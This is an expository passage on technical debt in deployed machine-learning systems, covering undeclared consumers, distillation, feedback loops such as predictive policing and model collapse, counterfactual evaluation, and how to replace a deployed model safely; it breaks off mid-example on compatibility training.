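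The provider knows that the news site is a customer, so the site is a declared consumer. But the provider doesn't know that the site's program relies on a one-word reply. Hyrum's law suggests that when a model has thousands of customers, almost any aspect of its behavior will matter to someone. Even inconsistency can be useful, since a team might ask the same question five times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that they may be wrong. A new version that gave the same answer every time, right or wrong, would remove that warning.

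Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, call heavy dependence on one model or vendor "platform-coupling debt". They list it alongside prompt debt, which includes long, contradictory or poorly versioned instructions. In their model, each kind of debt has a score d between 0 and 1, which changes from one period to the next as follows:

new d = (1 − φR)d + αXQ(1 − G) + ζVE,

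with the result kept between 0 and 1. The first term is the existing debt, less whatever the team repays through repair work R. The second is debt that the team adds itself, which grows with the pressure for changes X and the share of shortcuts Q and shrinks with good governance G. The last is debt that comes from outside. V measures how much the platform changes and E how exposed the application is to those changes, while φ, α and ζ set the strength of each effect.

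Because of the last term, a team's debt can grow even when the team does not touch its own system. Suppose the score starts at 0.30, the team makes no repairs or changes, ζ is 0.5 and V is 0.4. An application written closely around one model, with an exposure of 0.9, ends the period with a score of 0.48. An application with an exposure of 0.2, perhaps because it checks and standardises every reply before using it, ends at 0.34.

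Hydari and colleagues offer the equation as a management tool and illustrate it with a simulation of an accounts department. They don't measure how quickly such debt builds up in real companies, so their paper explains the mechanism but provides little evidence of how large the effect is. They also separate this debt from the recurring cost of running a system whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. Retesting after a change of model is part of that recurring cost, and a team with perfectly tidy prompts would still have to do it.

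If the provider keeps old versions available, the news site can stay on the one its prompt was written for. This postpones the work and may add to it. Google's engineers say the first major upgrade of a long-neglected system is so painful because the system contains more hidden assumptions, the people doing the work have less practice, and several years of changes arrive at once. Some companies then decide never to upgrade again, but a company that rents its model can't stick to that decision after the provider withdraws the old version.

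### Models trained on another model's answers

Anyone who can read a model's outputs can save them and use them to train another model. This is called distillation, and the original model is called the teacher and the new one the student. A company may distill its own model to get a smaller, cheaper one. An outsider can do it without the teacher's owner knowing, because each request may look like ordinary use.

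For a simple model, the copy can be exact. Suppose the news site's click model is a logistic regression with ten features, and a rival can see its scores. Each score p gives the rival one equation,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀.

There are eleven unknowns, the constant and ten weights. If the rival knows the features and the scores aren't rounded, it can work out all eleven unknowns from the scores of eleven suitably varied headlines. A limit on the number of requests would therefore give little protection. A language model has vastly more weights, so someone copying it needs far more answers and gets only an approximation.

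The student also tends to copy the teacher's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues warned of this when they considered training an updated model to imitate the old one's probabilities, as in distillation.

A student model can inherit a fault from examples that seem unrelated to the fault. Suppose a logging error makes the click model add 0.5 to the log-odds of any headline with a question mark, so that a headline with a real click probability of 0.02 scores 0.033. The rival trains its copy only on scores for sports headlines. Some of those contain question marks, so the copy learns the same weight and overrates medical headlines with question marks too. Checking the training data for medical errors would not reveal the problem, because the data contains no medical headlines.

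The rival could inspect and question the weight in a logistic regression, but no single weight in a neural network would reveal the fault. Narrow fine-tuning can change a language model's answers on unrelated subjects, so a developer who trains a student model on another model's answers about one subject may also change the student's answers on others.

A student model keeps working after its teacher is withdrawn, because what it learned is stored in its own weights on another company's computers and it makes no further requests to the teacher. If the news site repairs or retires its click model, the rival's copy goes on overrating question marks, and neither company sees a failure that would alert them to the problem. The refunds rule, by contrast, needs new fraud scores every day. If the fraud team switched its model off, the rule would fail and someone would complain, which would be disruptive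 but would reveal the dependency.

An undeclared consumer that reads the model's current output makes it harder for the owner to change the model's objective, because the change may break the consumer. A student doesn't obstruct the change, but it limits the effect by continuing to follow the old objective. If the news site stops predicting clicks because misleading headlines attract them, the rival's copy will still predict clicks, and so will any model trained on that copy's scores.

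## Feedback loops that run through the world

The rival's copy depends on the news site's click model but does not influence it. Often the influence runs both ways, because a model's output changes people's behavior, which becomes data for the next round of training.

Sculley and colleagues distinguish direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as the click model does when it keeps a headline off the front page. A hidden loop runs between two systems, which may share no code. On a shopping page, for example, one system might pick the products and another the reviews. If a new version of the review system leads people to click on different products, the product system's training data changes even though its owners have changed nothing. An undeclared consumer can create a hidden loop if its actions affect the inputs of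 the model whose output it uses.

Both kinds of loop cause what Sculley and colleagues call analysis debt, the difficulty of predicting, before a model's release, how it will behave. A test on last month's log can't include the changes that the release will cause. Gradual loops are also harder to notice, for example when a team updates its model only a few times a year.

### Headline size and click rate

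The 2014 paper, as quoted in *Machine Learning*, describes a hidden loop on a news site. A model predicts the click rate of each headline, and a separate module that sets the font size starts to use that prediction as an input. Larger headlines attract more clicks, so the model learns to predict a higher rate, and the module then enlarges the headline again. The Google engineers could easily imagine such a system enlarging every headline "gradually and endlessly".

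Whether the growth is endless depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose a headline has a click rate of 2% in the smallest type, and the model always predicts the rate from the previous round. Larger type adds k times that prediction, so

next rate = 2% + k × current rate.

The numbers here are illustrative. The click rate stops changing when it reaches 2% / (1 − k). With k = 0.5, it goes from 2% to 3%, 3.5% and 3.75%, and settles at 4%. With k = 0.9, it settles at 20%, but much more slowly, reaching only 13.7% after ten rounds. With k = 1, it gains two percentage points every round, and with a larger k it grows faster and faster, so it never settles. On a real site, screen size would end the growth, and a click rate can't exceed 100%.

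Neither team would see an obvious fault. Once the rate has settled, the model's predictions match the clicks, and the font module gives popular headlines larger type, as its designers intended.

The loop also makes experiments misleading. Suppose k is 0.9, the click rate has settled at 20%, and an editor finds a style of headline that raises the small-type rate from 2% to 2.2%. The click rate is 20.2% after one round but eventually settles at 22%, so a one-round test would find only a tenth of the effect. If the font module were removed, the click rate would fall to 2% at once, but the model would keep predicting 20% until somebody retrained it.

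### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. The loss on a data point z is ℓ(z; θ). Retraining then follows the rule

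θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ).

Each new model is the best fit to the data the previous one produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The constants have the following meanings:

- ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the distribution of data moves by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
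- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. It has to be greater than zero, a condition known as strong convexity.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when either the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the headline example with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is k, so the condition for convergence is k < 1.

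If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. One counterexample works like a navigation app that warns drivers off a road whenever it predicts at least a 50% chance of a jam. The warning clears the road, so the retrained model predicts no jam. The app stops warning drivers, they return, and the road jams again. The predicted probability of a jam alternates between 0 and 1 for as long as the app keeps retraining on the latest data.

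More recently, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo proved that certain learning methods lead to approximate stability however the data change in response to the model. Their average loss comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. The stable solution is a mixture, in which the owner picks at random from all the models the method has produced. The navigation app would then warn drivers on some days and not on others.

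A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error, because a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. In the headline example with k = 0.9, the stable model correctly predicts a 20% click rate, and its average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A model that always predicted zero would keep the headline in the smallest type. Readers would then click 2% of the time, so the average squared error would be 0.02. Retraining would move away from that model, because the 2% of clicks would push the prediction up again. The news site wouldn't want to keep that model either, because its lower error comes with fewer clicks.

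Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. The two models are therefore close when the data respond weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples with a stronger response in which ε is still below γ/β, so retraining converges, but the stable model has the highest loss of any model. A team that sees its model stop changing can conclude that the loop has settled, but the model may still be poor.

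These mathematical results are hard to apply because an owner seldom knows ε. Perdomo and colleagues also ran simulations with real credit records, but they had to assume how loan applicants would react to the model.

### Several models learning at once

In a hidden feedback loop, one team's data depend on other teams' models as well as its own. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of travel times on a road, which depend on the combined recommendations of several navigation apps. With n models in such a loop, the data for model i come from a distribution Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) that depends on all of them.

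Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose stock-market models affect each other's trades. Suppose company A's model buys 10,000 shares a day, plus one for every share company B bought the day before, because B's purchases pushed the price up. B's model buys 10,000 shares a day, plus one for every two shares A bought the day before. Purchases settle at 40,000 shares a day for A and 30,000 for B.

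B's engineers then improve their model's ability to detect rising prices, and it now buys 10,000 shares plus 0.9 times A's total. Daily purchases settle at 200,000 shares for A and 190,000 for B. A's purchases have grown fivefold although nobody at A has changed anything. If B's model matched A's purchases in full, both companies' purchases would keep growing until one ran out of money or other traders pushed the price down. These numbers are again illustrative, but a team can't judge the strength of a hidden loop from its own system, because that strength depends on the product of the two responses and each company knows only its own.

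*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium among models that influence one another's data. In a stable equilibrium, every model is the best fit to the data that all the models currently produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no owner could reduce its loss by switching to another model, even after allowing for how the switch would change its data. Repeated retraining leads to a stable equilibrium under mild assumptions, but finding a Nash equilibrium efficiently requires stronger ones. Teams that only keep retraining may therefore settle on a set of models even though at least one team could reduce its loss by accounting for its effect on the data and switching.

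### Police patrols

Direct loops can turn a small difference between two places into a very large one. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a mathematical model with one police officer and two neighbourhoods. Each day the officer chooses a neighbourhood at random, with probability proportional to its number of recorded incidents, and adds any crime discovered there to the record.

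Suppose a visit to neighbourhood A has a 10% chance of discovering a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. The right division of patrols is 47.6% to A and 52.4% to B. But if the record reaches that division, the officer goes to B more often and also finds more crime per visit there, so only 45.2% of new entries come from A. The share of visits to A keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B.

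Even if neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the final division of recorded incidents between them depends on the starting record and on chance, so it may not be equal. If each neighbourhood starts with one recorded incident, every final division is equally likely.

One study simulated police patrols using data from Oakland, California. The two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, while estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 new incidents a day. In proportion to these rates, the first neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, the model assigning patrols moved towards sending all of them there.

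The outcome was much less extreme when the record also included crimes reported by residents, which enter the data regardless of where officers patrol. With equal weight on reported and discovered crime, the formula in the paper implies that the first neighbourhood would receive about 60% of patrols, which is still too many but a much smaller error than 100%. The size of the problem depends heavily on how much of the data the police collect themselves. The simulation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols do not affect their reports.

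Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol, a commercial program that some US police departments used. They retrained it on the previous 180 days of incidents and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. When it used only crime that patrols discovered, its predictions varied widely between runs and did not converge to the correct rates.

Their remedy is to discard some incidents before they reach the program. If the police go to A with probability 90% and to B with probability 10%, the department keeps each incident discovered in A with probability 10% and each incident discovered in B with probability 90%. If crime is equally common in both places, A and B then contribute equally to the data. With this change, PredPol's predictions were still noisy but varied around the correct rates.

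The remedy doesn't require access to the program's internals, so a police department could break this loop without replacing its model. But the remedy corrects only for the number of visits. If officers record more offences per visit in one neighbourhood for the same amount of crime, the program will still send too many patrols there.

### Predictions that lead to treatment

A medical model that successfully guides treatment can distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose that out of 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results, 40 die if untreated and 20 die if treated, and that doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The first model correctly predicts a risk of 40%, so doctors treat these patients and only 20 die. A new model trained on those records predicts a risk of 20%, so doctors stop treating patients with this pattern and 40 out of 100 die again. Retraining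 on the newest records brings the prediction back to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

Real doctors don't follow a model so strictly, and hospitals rarely train only on the latest patients. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated more realistic versions using the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions to hospitals in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatments worked. They set each model to catch 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, and measured its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly leaves unflagged.

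In one simulation, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once. In another, the hospital introduced a model that predicted acute kidney injury before creating the death model. The death model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because treatment prompted by the kidney model had already changed the records. When the hospital used both models at the same time, they formed a hidden loop in which each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

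The ranges are wide because the results depend on how clinicians respond, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The study covers only one kind of model and shows what could happen under its assumptions. It includes no measurements from a hospital where such a decline had occurred. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They suggest that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model, so that a later team can distinguish patients who were never in danger from those who survived because of a warning.

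### Models trained on model-written text

Language models can train on text that earlier models wrote, because people publish so much of it online. Shumailov and colleagues described a resulting danger in 2024 and called it model collapse. As *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarizes it, repeated training on generated data makes the rare parts of the original distribution disappear.

Suppose one word in 1,000 of human text is "isthmus", and a model learns word frequencies from a random sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain "isthmus". If it doesn't, a model that just reproduces the sample's frequencies will never write the word, nor will any later model trained only on its output. A common word is far less likely to vanish this way.

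Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that model collapse happens when each generation of synthetic data replaces the data before it. They found that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add the synthetic data to it.

The difference is easy to calculate for a model that estimates only an average. Suppose each generation draws n data points with standard deviation s from the previous model. If the new data replace the old, the variance of the error after t generations is

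t × s²/n.

If the data accumulate, the latest batch makes up only 1/t of the total, and the variance is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × s²/n,

which never exceeds 1.65 × s²/n. After 100 generations, the error variance is 100 times that of the first model with replacement, but only 1.63 times with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar contrast for linear regression, where the error grows steadily with replacement and stays bounded with accumulation. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result by proving that the contrast holds with probability one and not just on average.

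Accumulated data is still worse than all-real data. The 99 synthetic batches made the estimate slightly worse, while 99 more real batches would have reduced the error variance to 0.01 × s²/n. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly cites a finding that models trained on accumulated data are worse than models trained only on real data.

Others doubt that accumulation is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persisted when developers mixed real and synthetic data, and another that argues accumulation only delays it. Part of the disagreement is probably about what "collapse" means, since a model can lose much of its variety while its error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list at least four phenomena that researchers have studied under similar names, including unlimited growth in error and the loss of all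 but a few kinds of output.

Work from 2026 has made the conditions for model collapse more precise without settling the dispute. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) considers systems that first select the relevant inputs and then fit a model to them. If the selection step drops an input that matters, keeping the old data for the fitting step can't bring it back. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that speakers of less common languages may see collapse earlier, because their text is in the thinly covered parts of the data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a criterion for avoiding collapse even when nobody can tell real data from generated data, but only for estimating a normal distribution.

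For the web as a whole, accumulation is the more realistic assumption, because old pages mostly remain available. A company that trains only on recent text is closer to replacement. It can reduce the risk by archiving data from before its first model went into use, so that future teams can train on data that model did not affect. Sculley and colleagues recommend isolating some data from a model's influence for the same reason.

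### Judging a new objective on old logs

Suppose the news site switches its objective from clicks to thirty-second reads. Even if it has recorded reading times for years, nearly all its front-page data come from headlines that the click model favoured. A long report with a plain headline may be what the site should now promote, but the site has little front-page data on such reports because few readers saw them there.

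The data can also mislead about the items that the old system did show. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) examined ads on Bing. Users clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time when the ad above it had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time when the ad above it had a low one, so a strong first ad seemed to help the second. But the pattern reversed both among second ads with low predicted click rates (4.8% below a strong first ad, 5.1% below a weak one) and among those with high predicted click rates (15.6% and 18.1%). The likely explanation is that people who search for something to buy click more on every ad.

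If the old system made some of its choices at random and logged the probabilities, engineers can correct for the selection by reweighting. They give each logged display the weight

probability under the new system / probability under the old system.

Suppose the old system showed the plain headline on one visit in 1,000 and the new one would show it every time. Each logged display then gets a weight of 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. In a log of 10,000 visits, the headline appears about ten times, so the estimate depends on about ten readers. If six of them stayed for thirty seconds, the estimated rate is 60%. If a seventh had stayed that long, it would be 70%.

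If the real rate is 60%, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 6 million logged visits. Showing the headline on purpose would give the same precision after 2,400 visits. If the old system never showed the headline, its probability was zero, and no weight can make up for the missing data. This is usually the case for headlines below a fixed threshold.

Bottou and colleagues limit the damage from very large weights by setting a maximum and discarding any display that exceeds it. They then calculate how much the discarded displays could have changed the result. With a maximum of 100, the site would discard every display of the plain headline and conclude that its rate lies between 0 and 100%. A range this wide means the team needs different data. If the uncertainty came mainly from a small sample, the team could wait for more data of the same kind.

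An experiment on Bing tested the approach by multiplying the minimum score an ad needed to appear above the search results by a random number, which was between 0.52 and 1.74 for 95% of pages. The experiment used 22 million pages collected over five weeks to estimate what would have happened with other minimum scores. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages with minimum scores about 18% lower. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the search results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue per page.

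This is strong evidence that randomisation can be cheap and useful, because it comes from a live system and includes a direct check. But it supports using the method only for moderate changes, because the estimates became much less certain outside the range the experiment had explored, and a new objective may favour items far outside that range. The method also assumes that users and advertisers don't change their behaviour in response. In the headline example, it could estimate the first increase of 0.2 percentage points but would miss the rest of the eventual 2-point increase.

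Exploring more widely would lose the news site more clicks. Suppose the site has a million front-page displays a day and gives 1% of them to stories chosen at random. If random stories have a click rate of 1% and the usual ones have a rate of 3%, the site loses 200 of its 30,000 daily clicks, or about 0.7%. With 500 stories to choose from, each gets only 20 random displays a day and would need 120 days to reach 2,400, by which time it would be out of date. The site would have to pool the results for similar stories and learn, for example, how investigations with plain headlines do in general. Sculley and colleagues note that bandit algorithms, which continually decide how much to explore, are the correct solution in theory but do not necessarily work well with so many possible choices.

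A hospital has less freedom, since it can't withhold treatment from patients at random just to improve its next model. The news site can randomise what it displays, but it has to start early. Bottou and colleagues could use one set of randomised data to answer many questions, including some about rules they had not tried. A site that has logged random displays and reading times for a year can test a new objective on them straight away, at least roughly, while one that has never randomised must first collect data for weeks or months.

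## Measuring the debt and replacing a deployed model

Before replacing a model, a team wants to know how many other systems depend on it and how much work the change will cause. Published research helps little with either question. Researchers have counted the papers that discuss each kind of debt, searched code for comments in which programmers admit to debt, and surveyed practitioners. These methods all tend to miss dependencies between systems.

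### Counting papers

*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and identifies 31 types of debt. The table shows the two most common types and five from the 2015 Google paper. Data debt covers missing, biased or undocumented data. Glue code connects packages that nobody designed to work together. Boundary erosion happens when components bypass the interfaces that should separate them.

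| Type of debt | Studies (of 60) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data debt | 27 | 45% |
| Glue code | 18 | 30% |
| Hidden feedback loops | 9 | 15% |
| Undeclared consumers | 6 | 10% |
| Entanglement | 4 | 6.67% |
| Correction cascades | 4 | 6.67% |
| Boundary erosion | 3 | 5% |

These are shares of papers, so they don't mean that one production system in fifteen is entangled. The Google paper is one of the sources for each of the last five rows. That leaves three other papers on entanglement, one of them a perspective piece based on experience.

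The search terms also affected the counts. Tukur and colleagues searched for phrases such as "technical debt", "anti-patterns" and "smell", so they could easily have missed a paper that studied feedback loops under another name, such as performative prediction. They also define a correction cascade differently, as a fix that causes new defects elsewhere. In their example, which doesn't involve one model correcting another, a team adjusts the threshold of a model that predicts which customers will leave, and the change disrupts a marketing program that groups customers by the same threshold.

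### Counting comments in code

Programmers often leave notes such as "TODO: fix this properly" next to code they are unhappy with. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt and can search for it in hundreds of thousands of comments.

Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, examined 340,840 comments from public Python files that used language-model services, in a dataset from January 2024. In 6,042 of the comments (1.77%), developers admitted technical debt. In a sample of 998 of these, 181 concerned language models in particular. The most common subjects were prompts (66), settings such as output randomness (45) and the frameworks that connect a program to a model (43). The rest concerned cost (21) and fine-tuning or examples in prompts (6).

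*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compares 477 public repositories, divided equally among language-model software, other machine-learning software and software without machine learning.

| | Language-model | Machine-learning | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time before removal | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
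| Share of debt comments removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Share removed, first debt comment in each file | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The first row offers little support for the idea that machine-learning code is far worse than ordinary code. Even these modest differences are uncertain. The researchers checked 377 of the comments their detector had flagged in language-model software and found that 44% did not admit debt. Correcting for this would lower the 3.95% to about 2.2%. They did not check the other two groups in the same way, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

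The last row is more striking. Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude that the earliest shortcuts in a file become part of its structure and then take too much work to revisit. That may be right, but there are other explanations. Nobody has a reason to remove a comment that the detector flagged by mistake. Programmers also sometimes do the work but leave the comment, often enough that the study has a category for it.

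The timing data also warrant caution. The study gives a median of 1,144 days before a file in language-model software gets its first debt comment. But it selected repositories developed since November 2022 and finished collecting them in early November 2025, about 1,100 days later, so the median is longer than the whole period.

Even perfect detection would reveal little about debt between systems, because a comment contains only what its author knows about the code. At the payments company, the fraud team can't write "TODO: warn the refunds team" if it has never heard of the refunds rule. The refunds engineer has no reason to flag a line that sends scores above 0.8 to a reviewer, since the line works. A feedback loop through customers' behaviour may not correspond to any particular line of code.

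Developers sometimes record in comments how a known dependency affects their code. One comment in the 2026 study reads "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a software library. Another describes a workaround for a missing tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads. In both cases the developer knew which outside product caused the problem. Selvanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out debt that is implicit, systemic or not admitted.

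### Asking practitioners

Surveys can cover problems that leave no trace in code. Recupito, Pecorelli and colleagues (2024), in *Technical debt in AI-enabled systems*, asked 53 AI practitioners about the prevalence, severity and impact of several kinds of debt. Tukur and colleagues cite the survey on undeclared consumers and correction cascades, and describe the practitioners' methods for managing debt as mostly ad hoc and manual.

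Teams can report an undeclared consumer only after they discover it. Suppose 60 of 100 teams have one, but only 15 of them have made a change that exposed it. A survey would then find a prevalence of 15%, even if everyone answered honestly. Teams that seldom change their models would be the least likely to report one, although they may have the most left to discover.

A study's design can exclude these problems. Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, listed 34 possible causes of debt and discussed them with nine practitioners, who considered 24 of them highly relevant. Fourteen of the 24 concerned data preparation. The researchers had listed no causes for deployment or monitoring, the phases in which other programs begin to use a model's output, on the grounds that these phases don't usually produce machine-learning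 code.

Companies could collect better evidence by recording, for each model replacement, how many consumers the team knew about beforehand, how many more it found during the change, and how many days of work each one required.

### Finding the model's consumers

If the payments company decides to replace its fraud model, it must first find everything that uses the scores, and each of the usual methods misses some uses.

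| Method | Finds | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Programs and people that read the score table | Readers of copies, and jobs that run less often than the log goes back | Storing and searching the logs |
| Lineage records, which link each table to the jobs and tables that use it | Copies, and models trained on the scores | Spreadsheets and anything else outside the recorded tools | Making every job report its inputs and outputs |
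| Access restrictions | Current readers, who have to ask for permission | Copies that people made earlier | Delays for legitimate users |
| Short planned outages | Consumers that fail visibly without new scores | Jobs that don't run during the outage, or that continue with old or missing scores | Harm while the scores are unavailable |

The team can also use two methods together to estimate how many consumers it has missed. Suppose the access log shows 20 programs, and a questionnaire sent to every team produces 15, of which 10 are also in the log. The log contains two-thirds of the programs from the questionnaire. If it also contains two-thirds of all consumers, the total is 30. The team has found 25 different programs, so about five are probably still missing. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same programs, as they might with a forgotten script that reads an old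 copy.

A planned outage is a more direct test, but it can miss jobs that run infrequently. A one-hour outage has only about a 4% chance of catching a job that runs for a few seconds once a day at an unknown time. Outages at different hours would eventually catch daily jobs but could still miss a report that runs at the end of each quarter.

Some consumers fail silently. If the refunds rule treats a missing score as zero, it will send no requests to a reviewer during the outage, and no program will report an error. With 1,000 suspicious requests a day, an hour's outage would let about 42 through without review. The fraud team should keep the first outages short and monitor payments and refunds as well as waiting for complaints.

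These methods identify which programs read the scores, but not which properties of the scores each program relies on, so someone still has to ask each program's owners how they use the scores.

### Removing inputs nobody needs

A replacement with fewer inputs will be easier to build and maintain. According to *Machine Learning*, models accumulate inputs that are no longer useful, that engineers added in a bundle without checking each one, or that improve accuracy too little to justify the complexity they add.

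Leave-one-feature-out testing, which retrains the model without each input in turn, can identify many of these. But a team can't remove every input that looks unnecessary at once. Suppose shares and comments each have a true weight of 1 in the news site's model and their correlation is 0.99. Dropping either one loses only about 0.5% of the predictable variation, so both look unnecessary, but dropping both loses all of it. The team has to remove one input, then retest the rest.

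Random variation between training runs can also hide a small loss of accuracy. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across random seeds, and removing an input lowers the average by 0.05 points. Comparing one run with the input to one without it can't reliably detect this loss. With 32 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.025 points, half the size of the loss. Testing 500 inputs this way would take about 16,000 training runs, so most teams will test only the inputs that are expensive or fragile.

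Better records make the work easier. *Machine Learning* quotes the Google engineers' report that an automated feature-management tool regularly let one team delete thousands of lines of feature-related code each quarter. The tool also often prevented new models from using broken or abandoned features. Engineers separately cleaned up one important system, removing tens of thousands of lines of unused experimental code. They then rewrote the system with a stricter interface, which made later experiments much easier and less risky.

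Meta automates the deletion of unused code and data across the company with a program called SCARF (Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework). To find unused code, SCARF combines analysis of the source code with records of what runs, then creates requests to delete what it finds (Meta, *Automating dead code cleanup*, 2023). It also finds and removes unused tables in live data systems (Meta, *Automating data removal*, 2023). When it can't act automatically, it prompts developers for information.

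Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) reports that SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code over five years. In the most recent year, it removed petabytes of unused data, covering 12.8 million data types in 21 systems. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), a conference paper about the same program, gives 104 million lines for the last year alone. The deletion rates in the two papers therefore differ by a factor of about five.

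These figures show that a large company can remove dependencies on a huge scale when it invests in tools. But they cover only what Meta deleted, and most of that was probably easier to remove because nothing was using it. A tool that looks for unused assets would correctly keep an old model with one forgotten consumer, because that model is still in use.

A program can also look more widely used than it is. Norman (2023), describing automated code deletion at Google, discusses libraries that only tests use. The deletion system matches each test to its library by comparing their names. Norman also reports that many engineers appreciate the help, but not everyone likes receiving automatic requests to delete code they wrote, so a company has to persuade people as well as build the tool.

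### Running the old and new models side by side

Once the new fraud model is ready, the company can run it in the background. Both models score every live payment, but only the old model's scores trigger any action. This roughly doubles the computing needed for scoring, but it lets the team see that the number of refund requests scoring above 0.8 will fall from 1,000 a day to 400. That drop is easier to notice than a small change in the average score.

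Running the new model in the background can't show how customers or fraudsters would react to its decisions. It may not even show which model is more accurate. If the old model blocked a payment that the new one would have approved, the company may never learn whether that payment was fraudulent.

The next step is to let the new model decide a small share of cases. This exposes errors that appear only when other programs act on its scores, while limiting the harm, but such a small trial will often miss rare failures. Suppose the company handles 100,000 payments a day and one in 10,000 causes the new model to fail badly. If the model decides 1% of payments, the chance of seeing at least one such failure on a given day is about 10%. The chance rises to 63% if the model decides 10% of payments.

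*Machine Learning* recommends two simple alarms for live systems. One compares the number of events the model predicts with the number that occur. If the probabilities for one day's payments add up to 500 frauds but 900 occur, something is wrong. This check is incomplete because a model that gives every payment the average probability would pass. The other alarm limits how many actions the system can take. It would stop a new version that suddenly blocked ten times as many payments as usual.

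### Keeping old signals available

Consumers can rarely all move to a new model on the same day. The fraud team can publish the new scores under a new name and keep the old scores available until every consumer has switched. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen version of a signal in this way.

When the fraud team freezes the model's weights, it also has to preserve the old inputs, much as the Weather Service kept the interim Eta model running for its old forecast equations. Otherwise, if another team changes how the company counts a customer's previous payments, the frozen model will receive different inputs and give different scores. A frozen fraud model also gradually becomes less accurate for its remaining users as fraudsters change their methods.

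Each extra version of a signal requires more testing. If a downstream model uses three signals and each has four versions, there are 64 combinations. A fixed end date for every old version limits this number, provided the company enforces it.

Translating new scores into old ones takes less work. The team can match them by rank, so that a payment in the top 2% under the new model receives the score that used to mark the top 2%. The refunds team then still gets about 1,000 requests a day to review. But the translated scores no longer match real probabilities, so they would make the finance department's forecast of losses inaccurate. The translation is also a correction layer that the fraud team will have to update or remove the next time it changes the model.

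A company can replace even a very large system with many consumers. Meta (2026) describes replacing the architecture of its entire data ingestion system, which copies several petabytes of data a day from its social graph into a data warehouse for use in analytics, reports and other data products. However, the system is not a machine-learning model, and the new version still supplies copies of the same social graph. The case is therefore evidence that a company can replace a component with many dependents, but weaker evidence that it can change what the component's output means.

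### Training for compatibility

The team can also train the new model to behave more like the old one. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, weighted by λ, for new errors on cases the old model got right.

A small example shows the penalty's drawback. Suppose 100 payments look identical to the new model, 55 of them fraudulent and 45 legitimate. The old model used different inputs and correctly classified 15 of the frauds and 30 of the legitimate payments. Without the penalty, the new model labels all 100 as fraud. It gets 55 right, but it makes 30 errors on payments the old model had classified correctly.

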